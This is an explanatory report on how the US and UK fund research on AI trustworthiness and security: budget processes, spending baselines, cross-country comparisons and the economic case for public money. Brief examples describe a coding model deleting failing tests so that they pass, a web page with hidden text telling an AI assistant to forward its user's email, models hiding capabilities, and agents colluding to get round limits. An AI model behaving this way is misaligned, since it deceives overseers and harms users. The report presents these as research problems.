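# How governments size and justify public research budgets for AI trustworthiness and security, compared with defence, health and basic science programmes

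## What is being funded and how a public research budget is made

Governments pay for research meant to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems reliable, robust, understandable, testable and hard to attack or misuse. Many researchers call this field AI safety, while officials tend to speak of trustworthiness, assurance or security. The term "AI trustworthiness and security research" covers all of these. The money comes from the same treasuries that pay for fighter aircraft, cancer trials and particle accelerators, so anyone who wants more of it has to justify it against those other uses.

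So far the sums are modest. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests advanced AI models for the federal government, had about $10 million to $11 million in fiscal 2026, going by the budget figures in the House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026). For the same year, the President asked Congress for just over $2.8 billion for all federal AI research and development, according to the National Science and Technology Council's *Networking and Information Technology Research and Development Supplement* (2026). Part of that $2.8 billion is also for research on secure and dependable AI, but the Council gives no separate sum for it, so the share that goes to safety can't be calculated from these two figures.

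Anyone who prepares or assesses such a budget needs to say how much a government should spend each year and why taxpayers should pay for it. The first step is to count what governments already spend, and the next is to set out the reasons for using public money. Defence, space, health and basic science programmes then offer precedents for justifying and sizing a budget. The remaining steps are to calculate the sum from ratios, expected losses and the work to be done, take the budget through a legislature, and check what the money bought.

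### What the research covers

Most of the field falls under six headings, which overlap a good deal.

- Evaluation means measuring what a model can do and how it behaves. A team might ask a model for help with the steps of making a biological weapon and score whether the answers would be of real use to a novice.
- Robustness is the ability to keep working properly on unusual or hostile input. A web page can carry hidden text telling an AI assistant to forward its user's email, and researchers look for ways to train the assistant to ignore it.
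- Interpretability is the attempt to explain a model's output from its internal computations, for example by finding the internal pattern that goes with giving an answer the model has the information to recognise as false.
- Alignment means getting a system to pursue what its developers and users intend. A coding model told to make some failing tests pass may simply delete the tests; alignment researchers study why training produced that behaviour and how to change it.
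- Securing model weights and hardware protects the numbers that store what a model has learned (the weights) and the machines that run it. A thief who copies the weights has the model. One defence is confidential computing, in which the chip shields data even from the operator of the machine while it processes them.
- Monitoring agents means watching AI models that act on their own. An example is software that reads the activity logs of many agents and raises an alarm when several of them work together to get round a limit.

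Policy documents divide the field differently. In *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, a policy memo for the Federation of American Scientists, Kraprayoon (2025) identifies three priorities: the science of evaluation, the security of hardware and infrastructure, and the measurement and security of agents. The National Science and Technology Council has a heading, "security and resilience of AI systems", that covers interpretability, controllability, steerability and defence against attacks on models. It does not list alignment separately, so an analyst who searched federal budgets for that word would miss work on controllability that belongs under it.

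Spending on AI trustworthiness can also be overcounted because governments often announce it together with spending on using AI to protect the country. The British package of October 2026, set out in HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026), includes a laboratory that will apply AI to detecting biological threats and a "cyber shield" that will use AI agents to defend networks. Both may be good uses of money, but neither is mainly research on whether AI systems are reliable. The same Budget gave £40 million to a National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents, according to Professional Security's *Budget comments*. The unit deals directly with AI systems going wrong, but its work seems closer to emergency response than to research.

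### Research, testing and standards

Even within the field, one budget line often pays for research, testing and standards writing, which produce different results. Research produces methods and knowledge that apply to many systems, such as a way of detecting that a model is concealing what it can do. Testing applies existing methods to a particular model, and the result becomes out of date when the developer releases the next version. In standards writing, companies and governments agree on how to run a test or report its result, and most of the expense is staff time.

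The distinction between testing and research matters when sizing a budget, because doubling the money for testing does not necessarily fund any new research. The cost of testing rises with the number of models that need a test and the speed at which new ones appear, while the cost of research depends more on how many open problems there are and how many people can work on them.

Budget titles are a poor guide to how money is divided among research, testing and standards. CAISI is part of a National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) programme whose title refers to measurement and standards. Yet according to the House Science Committee, the increase requested for fiscal 2027 would put $11 million into evaluating American and foreign systems for capabilities, vulnerabilities and security threats. Another $5 million would go to researching and publishing evaluations of frontier models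 (the most capable ones) and to promoting AI that protects "free speech and American values". In Britain, HM Treasury announced an additional £120 million for the AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's counterpart, as a single sum covering testing, research and technical standards. Finding the research share would require asking the institute how it divides its staff and computing among the three.

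### How a request becomes money in the United States

The US Constitution bars money from leaving the Treasury without an appropriation made by law, so the President's budget request is only a proposal. The President's Office of Management and Budget compiles it with the agencies over nine months or longer, according to USAFacts' *How does the government budget process work?*. The President must send it to Congress by the first Monday in February, though it can arrive late, as the fiscal 2026 request did on 2 May 2025.

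An authorization is a separate kind of law that creates or continues a programme and may name a sum for it. *The Appropriations Process* (Saturno and Lynch, 2023) explains that an authorization provides no money and that Congress need not fund everything it has authorized. Under House and Senate rules, the named sum caps later appropriations. Congress can also appropriate money for a programme that has no current authorization, and the appropriation then in effect serves as the authorization. A headline reporting that Congress has "authorized" a large AI research programme therefore describes permission to fund it later.

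The appropriation is the law that gives an agency budget authority, meaning permission to enter into agreements, such as grants and contracts, that the Treasury will have to pay. The payments that follow are called outlays. Twelve subcommittees in each chamber hold hearings on the request, and each drafts one appropriations bill. NIST and the National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds university research, fall under the bill for Commerce, Justice and Science. The Pentagon's research agencies fall under Defense, the Energy Department's laboratories under Energy and Water, and the National Institutes of Health under a bill that also covers labour and education. Congress therefore does not regularly vote on a single sum for AI trustworthiness and security.

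Each subcommittee also works under its own ceiling. Unless the full committee moves the ceilings, more money for CAISI normally has to come from something else in the Commerce, Justice and Science bill, perhaps NSF grants or the Justice Department. This weakens the comparison some advocates make between AI research and the price of a warship, which is funded in a different bill.

An appropriations act typically gives one lump sum to a whole account, which is a further difficulty for small programmes such as CAISI, whose share of its NIST account is under 1%. Detailed instructions usually come in the committee reports and explanatory statements that accompany the bill. These instructions do not bind agencies unless Congress writes them into the law, although Saturno and Lynch note that agencies tend to follow them.

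Congress seldom finishes appropriations before the fiscal year begins on 1 October. It then passes a continuing resolution, a temporary law that usually continues funding at the previous year's rate. USAFacts reports that continuing resolutions have covered at least some appropriations in every fiscal year since 1997. Most of them bar agencies from starting new programmes unless Congress includes an exception, known as an anomaly. The Congressional Research Service's *The Congressional Budget Process Timeline* puts the usual date of the final appropriations between December and May. An official who begins work on a proposal in May, nine months before the request is due, can therefore expect to wait between nineteen months and two years for the money. AI developers release several generations of models in that time. Supplemental appropriations can move faster, but Congress generally keeps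 them for urgent, unforeseen needs such as natural disasters.

### The United Kingdom and the European Union

In Britain, the bargaining over budgets happens mostly inside the government. Every few years the Treasury, the finance ministry, runs a spending review that sets each department's limits for several years ahead. According to the Institute for Government's *What is a spending review?*, the chancellor, who heads the Treasury, invites bids by letter, and an economic forecast and the government's tax plans determine how much there is to share out. Treasury officials then challenge the bids, ministers negotiate one to one, and the chancellor issues settlement letters. The most recent review, HM Treasury's *Spending Review 2025* (2025), set day-to-day budgets up to 2028-29 and capital budgets up to 2029-30.

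A spending review has no legal force. Departments' right to spend comes from the annual Estimates, which Parliament turns into law through Supply and Appropriation Acts for one financial year at a time, April to March. Members of Parliament outside the government may propose reductions in some of the Estimates but never increases, according to the Institute for Government's *Government spending*. A British advocate therefore has to persuade a department to bid and the Treasury to agree, whereas an American one can hope that a sympathetic subcommittee will add money the President did not ask for. Parliament votes departments an advance before each year starts, usually 45% of the previous year's total, so that work can continue while the main Estimates go through.

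A four-year settlement gives a laboratory some basis for hiring but doesn't guarantee the money, because the annual Budget can change it. In the October 2026 Budget, the chancellor, John Healey, gave AISI its extra money but also asked departments to cut their capital budgets by 1% each from 2027-28 to 2029-30, to raise about £3 billion for defence. The next spending review comes in 2027, according to LBC's *Healey warns of more 'hard decisions' and departmental spending cuts*.

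The European Union funds research through multi-year programmes. The budget for the successor to Horizon Europe depends on negotiations among the member states, the European Commission and the European Parliament.

### Reading a sum

Plans published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, or DSIT (2025), allot AISI £60 million a year from 2026-27 to 2029-30. They also give the total, £240 million. Both figures are correct, but setting the £240 million beside CAISI's single year would make the British institute look four times as large as it is. Multi-year sums have to become annual ones before any comparison, which is impossible when the period is missing. HM Treasury stated no period for the additional £120 million. Spread over the three years to 2029-30, it would lift AISI from £60 million to £100 million a year; spent in one year, it would mean £180 million. (The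 same announcement gives another item, work on AI and jobs, as £10 million per year.)

US fiscal 2026 ran from October 2025 to September 2026, and Britain's 2026-27 financial year runs from April 2026 to March 2027, so the two overlap by only six months.

Budget figures also depend on the stage of the process they come from. The National Science and Technology Council lists final budget authority for 2024 alongside estimates from enacted appropriations for 2025 and the President's request for 2026. It adds that actual spending in high-priority areas tends to exceed the request, so part of any fall from 2025 to 2026 may come from comparing a request with enacted funding. One-off items also distort trends. The request for NIST in fiscal 2027 is $853.9 million, against $1,847.1 million enacted for 2026. About two-thirds of the drop comes from removing one-time projects that Congress had added,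 and the request for AI work at NIST goes up.

Then there is inflation. Current money (also called cash or nominal) is the sum at the prices of the year in which the government spends it. Real money is the same sum at the prices of one chosen base year:

real value = cash sum × (price index in the base year ÷ price index in the year of spending)

AISI's flat budget of £60 million a year shows the effect. If prices rise by 2% a year, the £60 million planned for 2029-30 will buy what about £56.5 million buys in 2026-27, and the four-year total of £240 million is worth about £233 million at 2026-27 prices. The correction is small over four years, but it completely changes a comparison between a modern budget and the Apollo programme sixty years earlier. Growth rates also need careful reading. The executive summary of HM Treasury's 2025 review describes departmental budgets as "growing by 2.3%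 across" the period, which a newcomer could mistake for the total cash increase. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *Spending Review 2025* (2025) puts growth over the parliament at 2.3% a year above economy-wide inflation, which comes to about 9.5% over four years, with inflation on top.

Dividing a budget by gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces in a year, makes it possible to compare countries of different sizes and decades that are far apart. In an economy of $30 trillion, roughly that of the United States, 0.01% of GDP is $3 billion. Governments also set targets as shares of GDP. Healey's Budget, for example, committed Britain to spending 3% of economic output on defence by 2030. A share of GDP shows how much of its income a country spends on something, but not whether the sum is enough for the task, because a laboratory needs the same computers in a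 small country as in a large one.

Some research support comes in forms other than money. The British biosecurity laboratory will have £100 million of public funds and up to £200 million in model credits from OpenAI and Anthropic, which let it use those companies' models without paying. The two sums should not be added together, because the laboratory cannot use credits to pay salaries or rent, the companies set the prices at which the credits are counted, and £200 million is a maximum. A fairer value for the credits is what the laboratory would otherwise have spent on the same models. Companies may also want something in return. In the research consortium that Kraprayoon proposes for the United States, firms would contribute model access and computing credits and receive shared rights and early access to the results.

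## Counting what governments already spend

Before asking for more money, an official needs a baseline of what governments already spend under a stated definition. Official accounts rarely include one for AI trustworthiness and security research, so analysts have to assemble it from budget tables, press releases and programme pages written for different purposes.

### How to build a baseline

The first step is to define which spending counts, because the definition can change the total more than any later step. One workable rule is to count a programme in full if its main purpose is to make AI systems reliable, understandable, testable or hard to misuse. If only part of a programme has that purpose, the analyst counts that part when the funder states its size, and otherwise lists the programme separately and leaves it out of the total.

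Some programmes are still hard to classify. In the UK government's *Government to create new lab to keep UK in the fast lane*, ministers offered up to £40 million for fundamental research that might reduce hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact) and unpredictability, and unlock new capabilities. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, later turned the plan into two laboratories with up to £60 million between them. The laboratories exist to produce AI breakthroughs in general, so the main-purpose rule excludes them, even though fewer hallucinations would make AI more reliable. Including them would add as much as AISI's budget for a year, and most of that money was still conditional. Each laboratory was to receive about £8 million at first, with the rest depending on an assessment in autumn 2026.

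The analyst next lists the bodies that may fund relevant work, including the safety institute, research councils, defence and intelligence research agencies, standards bodies and health regulators. For each one, the analyst tries to separate spending on research from spending on testing. Where the accounts don't allow this, grants to outside researchers give a minimum for research spending, and the institute's whole budget gives a maximum.

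The next step is to convert the sums to annual figures in a single currency. All the sterling conversions below use £0.7472 to the dollar, the rate that CNA's *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* used in October 2026. At that rate, £60 million is about $80 million.

The last step, removing double counting, takes the most patience. For example, AISI's £240 million for 2026-27 to 2029-30 is part of the £2 billion that the British government set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan, according to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*. Listing both amounts would count the institute's funding twice. Money is also counted twice when an institute gives out grants under a separate name, or when two governments pay into one fund and each announces the total.

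### The United States

The National Science and Technology Council's supplement on computing research, published in May 2026, gives the fullest account of American spending. It sorts the work of about two dozen agencies into twelve categories, including AI.

Core AI spending is the money in that category, which covers programmes mainly about AI. Crosscut spending is the AI share of programmes in the other eleven categories. If a robotics programme spends a third of its money on machine learning, the agency reports the whole programme under robotics and also enters that third in a separate crosscut table. The federal AI total is the sum of core and crosscut spending. The $7.8 billion requested for all computing research already includes the crosscut, so adding the two would count that money twice.

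| Core AI research, $ million | 2024 actual | 2025 estimate | 2026 request |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSF | 550.0 | 549.4 | 412.0 |
| Department of War, without DARPA | 359.4 | 429.9 | 340.3 |
| Department of Energy, without its nuclear security agency | 291.6 | 401.1 | 313.3 |
| Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA) | 322.3 | 323.9 | 241.8 |
| National Institutes of Health (NIH) | 290.3 | 289.2 | 171.9 |
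| Department of Agriculture | 102.0 | 102.0 | 92.0 |
| National Nuclear Security Administration | 60.0 | 79.9 | 82.3 |
| Department of Veterans Affairs | 47.0 | 49.0 | 51.0 |
| NIST | 41.6 | 47.1 | 47.8 |
| Food and Drug Administration | 86.3 | 38.3 | 36.4 |
| All other agencies | 86.5 | 47.6 | 45.2 |
| **Core total** | **2,237.0** | **2,357.4** | **1,834.0** |
| Crosscut total | 1,674.3 | 1,833.9 | 988.8 |
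| **Core and crosscut** | **3,911.3** | **4,191.3** | **2,822.8** |

A baseline should use the 2025 column, because the 2026 figures are only a request and Congress has since set different amounts for at least some of them. For example, it gave NSF about $8.8 billion for fiscal 2026, based on the comparison with the 2027 request in the House Science Committee's hearing paper. Treating $2.8 billion as current federal spending on AI research would probably understate that spending and make any proposed safety budget look like a larger share of AI research than it is.

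The 2025 column also needs correcting because it includes $104.9 million of supplemental core AI funding, of which $100 million went to the Department of War. Without the supplemental funding, the proposed cut in core AI research from 2025 to 2026 is about 19%, compared with 22% in the published totals.

The AI category has six focus areas, and these tables do not list any of them separately. Relevant work falls under at least three. One is AI security, another covers standards, benchmarks and evaluation frameworks, and a third includes research to make AI more robust, alongside work on learning, planning and reasoning.

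The crosscut table gives only weak evidence of spending on AI trustworthiness and security. Agencies estimated that $199.9 million of their cybersecurity and privacy research in 2025 was also AI research, and the request for 2026 was $65.6 million. The Council says this category particularly emphasises resilient and secure AI, but it also includes the use of AI to defend ordinary computer networks, and the table does not separate the two. The figure may therefore overstate spending on securing AI. It may also understate it, because the table has no row for DARPA, which had an estimated $261.9 million of cybersecurity research in 2025. Most of the remaining crosscut money has little to do with trustworthiness. NIH accounts for more than half of the crosscut total, chiefly for managing and analysing large data sets.

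The tables also omit at least one relevant agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the intelligence agencies. The Council lists IARPA as a participant, but neither it nor its parent office has a row. A count based on the supplement alone would therefore miss IARPA's TrojAI programme, which funded ways of detecting backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave when a particular input appears).

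NIST's spending is easier to follow because its budget lists AI separately. Congress provided $56.0 million for AI work in NIST's programme on critical and emerging technology in fiscal 2026, and the request for 2027 is $73.0 million, according to the House Science Committee. These sums don't match the $47.8 million in the table above, which comes from an earlier request that used different categories. The NIST line includes CAISI, whose 2026 budget is usually given as $10 million, although the proposed total of $27 million minus the requested increase of $16.053 million is just under $11 million. Nearly all of the $17 million increase for AI at NIST would therefore go to CAISI. The rest of NIST's AI work would stay at about $45 million to $46 million, with no growth after inflation.

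Beyond NIST, the analyst has to go programme by programme. NSF's Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, which began in 2023, funds university research on keeping machine-learning systems within safe limits. Two charitable funders, Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, contributed to its $20 million, so only part of that sum is public money. DARPA's AI Quantified programme looks for mathematical guarantees about what an AI system can do, and its SABER programme attacks military AI systems to find their weaknesses. These belong in the baseline under the main-purpose rule. The analyst can look for their annual cost in NSF's award records and the Pentagon's budget justifications, which break spending down much further than the supplement.

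The federal baseline is at least CAISI's $11 million. NIST's full $56 million is a reasonable wider figure, although some of it pays for general AI measurement. Spending above that is uncertain. Each 1% of the 2025 AI total that turned out to be trustworthiness research would add about $42 million, so a modest error in estimating that share would exceed NIST's full figure. The Council could remove most of this uncertainty by asking agencies for one more crosscut table, covering trustworthiness research, since they already estimate the AI share of their other programmes in the same way.

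### The United Kingdom

Britain's largest entry is AISI. According to DSIT, its budget for 2025-26 was £66 million, which some sources give as a yearly figure. Before the October 2026 Budget, the plan for the following four years was £60 million a year, a cash cut of 9% in the first year and no change after that. DSIT said this was enough to maintain current operations. It also warned that it may move funds between years and programmes, and that its final spending might differ from these figures.

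DSIT lists AISI's whole budget as research and development, including the money spent on testing models. Counting all of it as research would therefore overstate British research spending by the cost of that testing.

Several smaller programmes overlap with the institute.

- The Challenge Fund offers £5 million in grants of up to £200,000 each for work on problems such as AI misuse and the failure of critical systems. AISI leads it, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*, so the money probably comes out of the institute's own budget.
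- The Alignment Project, also led by AISI, funds outside research on keeping AI systems under human control and acting as intended. It has £27 million, of which OpenAI promised £5.6 million. Other companies, charities and a Canadian public institute also take part. The British public share is therefore below £21.4 million, and some or all of that may already be in AISI's £60 million.
- The Laboratory for AI Security Research started with £8.22 million of government money in November 2024. AISI, under its earlier name of AI Safety Institute, is one of the partners named in Cabinet Office's *UK and its allies must stay one step ahead*, along with the signals intelligence agency GCHQ and several universities. The announcement gives no period for the sum, and some of the work concerns AI as a tool for cyber defence.

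The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which backs high-risk research, runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. Its researchers are trying to build AI systems that are mathematically proven to behave safely in a defined task, such as balancing an electricity grid. ARIA announced £59 million for the programme, or about £15 million a year if spread over four years. ARIA's total budget is £220 million in 2026-27 and £400 million in 2029-30, and most of it goes to subjects other than AI safety.

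Excluding overlaps, the British baseline for 2026-27 is about £75 million (roughly $100 million), with £60 million for AISI and £15 million for Safeguarded AI. The security laboratory might add a few million more. For comparison, UKRI has committed £1.6 billion directly to AI over four years, or £400 million a year, according to the UK government's *Bold bet on AI to keep UK at forefront of science*. That £400 million is not entirely separate from safety research, because UKRI also delivers some programmes on DSIT's behalf and funds AI research through its wider budget.

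### The October 2026 package

The British announcement of 24 October 2026 shows how much a headline figure can differ from a baseline. The figure in CNA's headline was $800 million of AI security funding, or about £600 million. The items with stated amounts in HM Treasury's release add up to £621 million.

| Item | £ million | Count as trustworthiness and security research? |
|---|---|---|
| AISI | 120 | Yes, though it includes testing and standards |
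| National AI Biosecurity Initiative | 165 | No: AI for detecting disease threats, and medical countermeasures |
| National Cyber Shield and vulnerability centre | 130 | No: AI for defending networks |
| Sovereign AI Fund | 60 | No: investment in British AI companies |
| Research procurement scheme | 60 | Only contracts for AI security or assurance |
| Advanced Chip Design Academy | 18 | No: skills |
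| AI Economics Institute | 23 | No: effects on jobs and growth |
| Challenge prize and local partnerships | 45 | No: wider use of AI |
| **Total** | **621** | **120, plus any assurance contracts** |

The Treasury itself classified only £415 million as AI security spending. AISI's £120 million is 29% of that amount and 19% of the list's total. It is worth about $161 million, a fifth of the sum in the CNA headline.

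The procurement scheme is the one doubtful item. Its stated purposes include AI security, assurance and safe adoption, so it could in time pay for relevant research, but its first two contracts are for other work. The Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* reported on 2 December that one company will help the Ministry of Defence run AI across its systems and the other will try to make the government's AI computing cheaper. The same announcement puts the whole programme at £180 million. Adding this to the October money would very likely count the new funding twice.

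Later tallies of the package are larger. *Budget Bytes* (2026), from the technology industry's trade association, techUK, puts it at more than £700 million. Almost all of the difference arises because techUK lists £80 million for procurement, compared with £60 million in the Treasury's release, and adds a £60 million AI Pathfinder Fund. Neither change affects the amount for AISI.

Professional Security also reports £154 million for cyber defences in the Budget. This may well include the £130 million for the cyber shield and vulnerability centre, so adding it to the other figures without checking risks double counting. The same risk applies to the £10 million a year that the Treasury promised for understanding AI's effect on jobs, which seems to fund much the same work as the £23 million for the AI Economics Institute.

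The Treasury's release doesn't specify the period for AISI's £120 million, but it is most likely three years. The same list funds the AI Economics Institute "over the next three years", and DSIT's existing plans for AISI run to 2029-30, three years after the current year. If so, the extra £40 million a year would start in 2027-28 and raise AISI's budget to about $134 million a year. Until a settlement letter or departmental budget confirms the period, a careful baseline would show the £40 million on a separate line.

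### How much more Britain spends than the United States

Advocates of a larger CAISI often compare its funding with AISI's. Published ratios of AISI's funding to CAISI's range from almost six to one to about nine to one, and the figures above account for most of the variation.

The highest ratio, about nine, comes from dividing AISI's £66 million ($88 million) for 2025-26 by $10 million for CAISI. Using AISI's £60 million for 2026-27 and $11 million for CAISI gives a little over seven. A ratio of about six requires either crediting CAISI with around $14 million or dividing £60 million by $10 million without converting the currency. Seven to eight is the fairest estimate for 2026.

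Even that ratio compares only two institutions, and CAISI is a smaller part of the American effort than AISI is of the British one. If the American figure is NIST's full $56 million, Britain's institute is only 1.4 times as large. If it also includes DARPA, NSF and IARPA programmes, the United States might well spend more. The comparison does support the narrower point that Britain has put far more money into one specialised body that can test the most advanced models.

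The nine-to-one ratio could be out of date by 2027. If Congress grants the $27 million requested for CAISI for fiscal 2027, AISI's £60 million budget would be three times CAISI's. If AISI also received an extra £40 million a year, its budget would be five times CAISI's.

### Other governments

Judging by their announcements, most other governments spend much less through their specialised bodies. The sums below date from 2022 to 2025, and later budgets may have changed them. The dollar values are rounded, and those for Singapore use the exchange rate in The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*, which valued £120 million at S$205.2 million.

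| Government | Body or programme | Announced sum | Rough annual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | C$50 million over five years (2024) | $7 million |
| Singapore | Digital Trust Centre, which acts as its AI safety institute | S$50 million (2022) | $8 million if over five years |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | A$29.9 million (2025) | $5 million if over four years |
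| European Union | Contracts for technical help with the safety of general-purpose AI | €9.08 million (2025) | A few million dollars |
| India | Safe and trusted AI, part of the IndiaAI Mission | 204.6 million rupees over five years (2024) | Under $0.5 million |
| Japan | AI Safety Institute, inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency | Within the agency's budget | Not separable |
| South Korea | AI Safety Institute, inside a national electronics research institute | Within the institute's budget | Not separable |
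| China | China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of existing institutions | Within the members' budgets | Not separable |

The five rows with figures total perhaps $25 million a year, less than a third of AISI's budget. This almost certainly understates what these governments spend. The European row, for example, covers one set of contracts and leaves out the staff of the Commission's AI Office and the research on trustworthy AI that the EU funds through Horizon Europe. Singapore's row, however, counts too much, because its centre also works on privacy technology and other kinds of digital trust.

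India is one of the few countries where the share of an AI budget that goes to safe and trusted AI can be calculated, because the government published that figure as part of a larger AI budget. Safe and trusted AI receives 0.2% of the whole mission's budget of about 103.7 billion rupees.

China is the largest gap in the count. Its universities and state laboratories publish research on AI safety, but they pay for it from general research grants, and the association that represents China abroad is a coalition of these institutions. Entering zero for China would be wrong, so its entry is best left blank, although this makes any world total incomplete.

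### Company and charitable money

The field also receives private funding, which is harder to measure than government funding. The leading AI companies employ many of the field's researchers but do not report safety research as a separate cost. They would also struggle to separate it from other work, because making a model follow instructions more reliably improves both its safety and its sales.

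Anthropic had more than $12 billion in operating expenses in 2025, according to CNA. If 1% of that went to safety research, a share chosen purely for illustration, the sum would be $120 million, more than the annual budgets of AISI and CAISI combined. A public programme of $10 million or $20 million is therefore small beside what a single company could spend with little effect on its budget, and a baseline limited to governments is a poor guide to how much research is happening overall.

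Charitable spending is easier to trace because foundations publish their grants. Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the field's largest charitable funder, offered $40 million in a single call for technical safety proposals in 2025. Rough tallies for 2023 and 2024 put all charitable spending on AI safety at around $100 million a year. That total includes policy work and training as well as technical research, and much of it came from one funder. Spending could be much higher now, because AI company staff have since made large fortunes and some have promised to give theirs away.

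Publication counts offer a check that doesn't depend on budgets. Georgetown University's Emerging Technology Observatory found that about 2% of AI research articles from 2017 to 2022 concerned safety. Applying that share to the $4.2 billion of federal AI research in 2025 gives about $84 million, the same order of magnitude as NIST's $56 million plus a few programmes elsewhere.

The agreement is only weak evidence. The 2% covers papers from the whole world, regardless of who funded them, and it stops in 2022, the year ChatGPT was released. Companies often publish safety results as blog posts or technical reports, which such counts miss. Papers also vary widely in cost. A study that trains and tests large models may need more computing than a university department can afford, while a theoretical paper costs little more than a salary. The figure can help detect a baseline that is wrong by a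 factor of ten, but it should not be the basis for a budget request.

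## The reasons given for spending public money

Governments and advocates give five reasons for publicly funding research on AI trustworthiness and security: companies underinvest because much of the benefit goes to others, the research protects national security, people won't adopt AI they distrust, the research helps a country compete and shape technical standards, and it could prevent a catastrophe. Budget documents usually combine several of these, which makes it hard to set a sum because each reason supports a different programme. For example, underinvestment by companies is a reason to fund open research grants, while fear of foreign attack is a reason to fund classified testing by people with security clearances.

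### Benefits that a company cannot capture

The economic argument for public research funding is much older than the AI industry. *The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research* (1959), by the economist Richard Nelson, argues that a company pays for research only when its own gains cover the cost, while much of the gain from basic research goes to other people. Nobody can predict where a basic result will be useful, and a company with a narrow range of products can seldom use it. Patents help little, because a company cannot patent a fact of nature. Nelson expected firms with many product lines to do more basic research, since an unexpected result is more likely to suit one of them.

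Kenneth Arrow concluded in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention* (1962) that markets would spend too little on research, especially basic research. Knowledge is hard to sell because buyers cannot judge what a piece of information is worth until they have seen it, and then they no longer need to pay. Copying it costs almost nothing, so society gains most when everyone can use it free of charge, but then the discoverer earns nothing. A patent lets the discoverer earn money only by keeping some people from using the result. Research is also risky, and an investor who insures researchers against failure weakens their incentive to succeed.

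Suppose that a method for detecting hidden capabilities in a model would cost $10 million to develop. It would be worth $40 million in total to rival developers, their customers and the public, as well as to the company that developed it. That company captures a fifth of the value, or $8 million, so it would lose $2 million and turns the project down. Society forgoes a net gain of $30 million. In general, a company that captures a share *a* of a result's total value *V* will pay the cost *C* only if

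a × V > C

while society gains whenever V > C. With a = 0.2 and C = $10 million, results worth between $10 million and $50 million go unfunded. If the company could capture half the value, the range would shrink to between $10 million and $20 million.

AI safety research seems to fit this account fairly well. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, points out that economists find spillovers more often for intangible assets, such as algorithms, than for other assets. Much of the field is also very young, so a lot of the exploratory work Nelson had in mind is still to be done. His point about diversified firms complicates this, though. A few large companies dominate frontier AI, and each sells a model for almost every purpose, so they may capture more of a result's value than an ordinary manufacturer would.

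In the first US national AI research plan, published in 2016, the National Science and Technology Council assumed that industry would underinvest in some important areas because their results are public goods.

This theory supports grants for research that anyone can read and use, but it doesn't determine how large the budget should be. In principle the right budget is the cost of every worthwhile project that no company will fund, and nobody has listed those projects. Kraprayoon suggests that agencies could redirect 5% to 10% of their existing AI research money, which would have been about $210 million to $420 million in fiscal 2025. He also proposes a fellowship for early-career researchers, which would cost about $40 million a year, including small grants that some of the fellows would award. Measured returns to public research are averages over many fields, so they can't show whether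 AI trustworthiness and security research deserves more money.

### Would companies have paid anyway?

A grant adds nothing if a company would have done the same work without it. In the example above, a developer able to capture 30% of the value, or $12 million, would fund the project itself, so a grant would only replace the company's money. An official therefore has to assess each project's additionality, which is the difference between what would happen with the grant and what would happen without it.

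Companies have good commercial reasons to fix faults that their customers notice. Kraprayoon gives the examples of chatbots that provide bad customer service and self-driving cars that crash. Trout similarly argues that hallucinations keep AI out of high-stakes work such as core banking, so the company that solved them would gain a large advantage over its rivals. Companies have no such incentive to prevent rare disasters, because a company that spends heavily on prevention may have nothing to show its customers for years, while a competitor can spend the same money on a better product.

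Kraprayoon expects companies to leave gaps in all three of his priority areas. Explaining why models develop unexpected capabilities requires expensive fundamental research with little immediate return. Protecting AI infrastructure from foreign states takes years, and companies may fail to coordinate unless someone commits to buying the result. Failures that arise when many agents interact may go unmanaged because it's unclear who would be liable. The table applies the same test of whether companies would leave a gap more widely, and its last column is a rough judgement.

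| Work | Company's reason to pay | What public money would probably add |
|---|---|---|
| Reducing false answers and coding errors | Strong: customers choose the more reliable model | Little |
| Blocking common kinds of misuse | Fairly strong: bad publicity and lawsuits | Independent checks |
| Testing a new model for dangerous capabilities | Mixed: testing can delay a release | Independence and access to classified knowledge |
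| Explaining unexpected capabilities | Weak: high cost and slow returns | A good deal, if researchers publish |
| Protecting model weights from foreign states | Mixed: theft is costly, but so is the defence | Shared development and a committed buyer |
| Preventing failures among different companies' agents | Weak: unclear liability | Most of the work |

There is some evidence that companies neglect work on rare disasters. OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing it had secured by 2023 to aligning superintelligent systems, and later disbanded the team responsible. Trout also cites reports of companies that rushed tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after release. In a survey he cites, 70% of machine-learning experts wanted society to give safety research more priority. This is limited support for public spending, because researchers often want more research and the survey did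 not ask who should pay for it. Leading companies also publish work on interpretability and control that has no obvious commercial return, so officials can't assume a whole subject is unfunded just because the theory predicts it.

The model credits that OpenAI and Anthropic have offered the British biosecurity laboratory do not show that industry will pay for research on AI trustworthiness, because the credits are for the companies' own products and the laboratory mainly does other work. TechRadar's *The UK government wants to invest £100 million in a ‘world first’* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as saying of biological and other AI risks that "No company can sufficiently mitigate these on their own". Industry has also lobbied for more public spending. techUK asked for a larger AISI budget before the October 2026 package and called the extra £120 million a "welcome win". Its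 members may value a public good that none of them would fund alone, or they may simply want free testing, but in either case a company cannot provide an independent check on its own model, however much it spends.

Another objection is that safety research also makes AI more capable, so a government that pays for it may speed up the technology it is worried about. For example, researchers developed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers, partly to make AI do what people want, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Gan (2026) notes in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* that outsiders have trouble distinguishing safety research from capability research.

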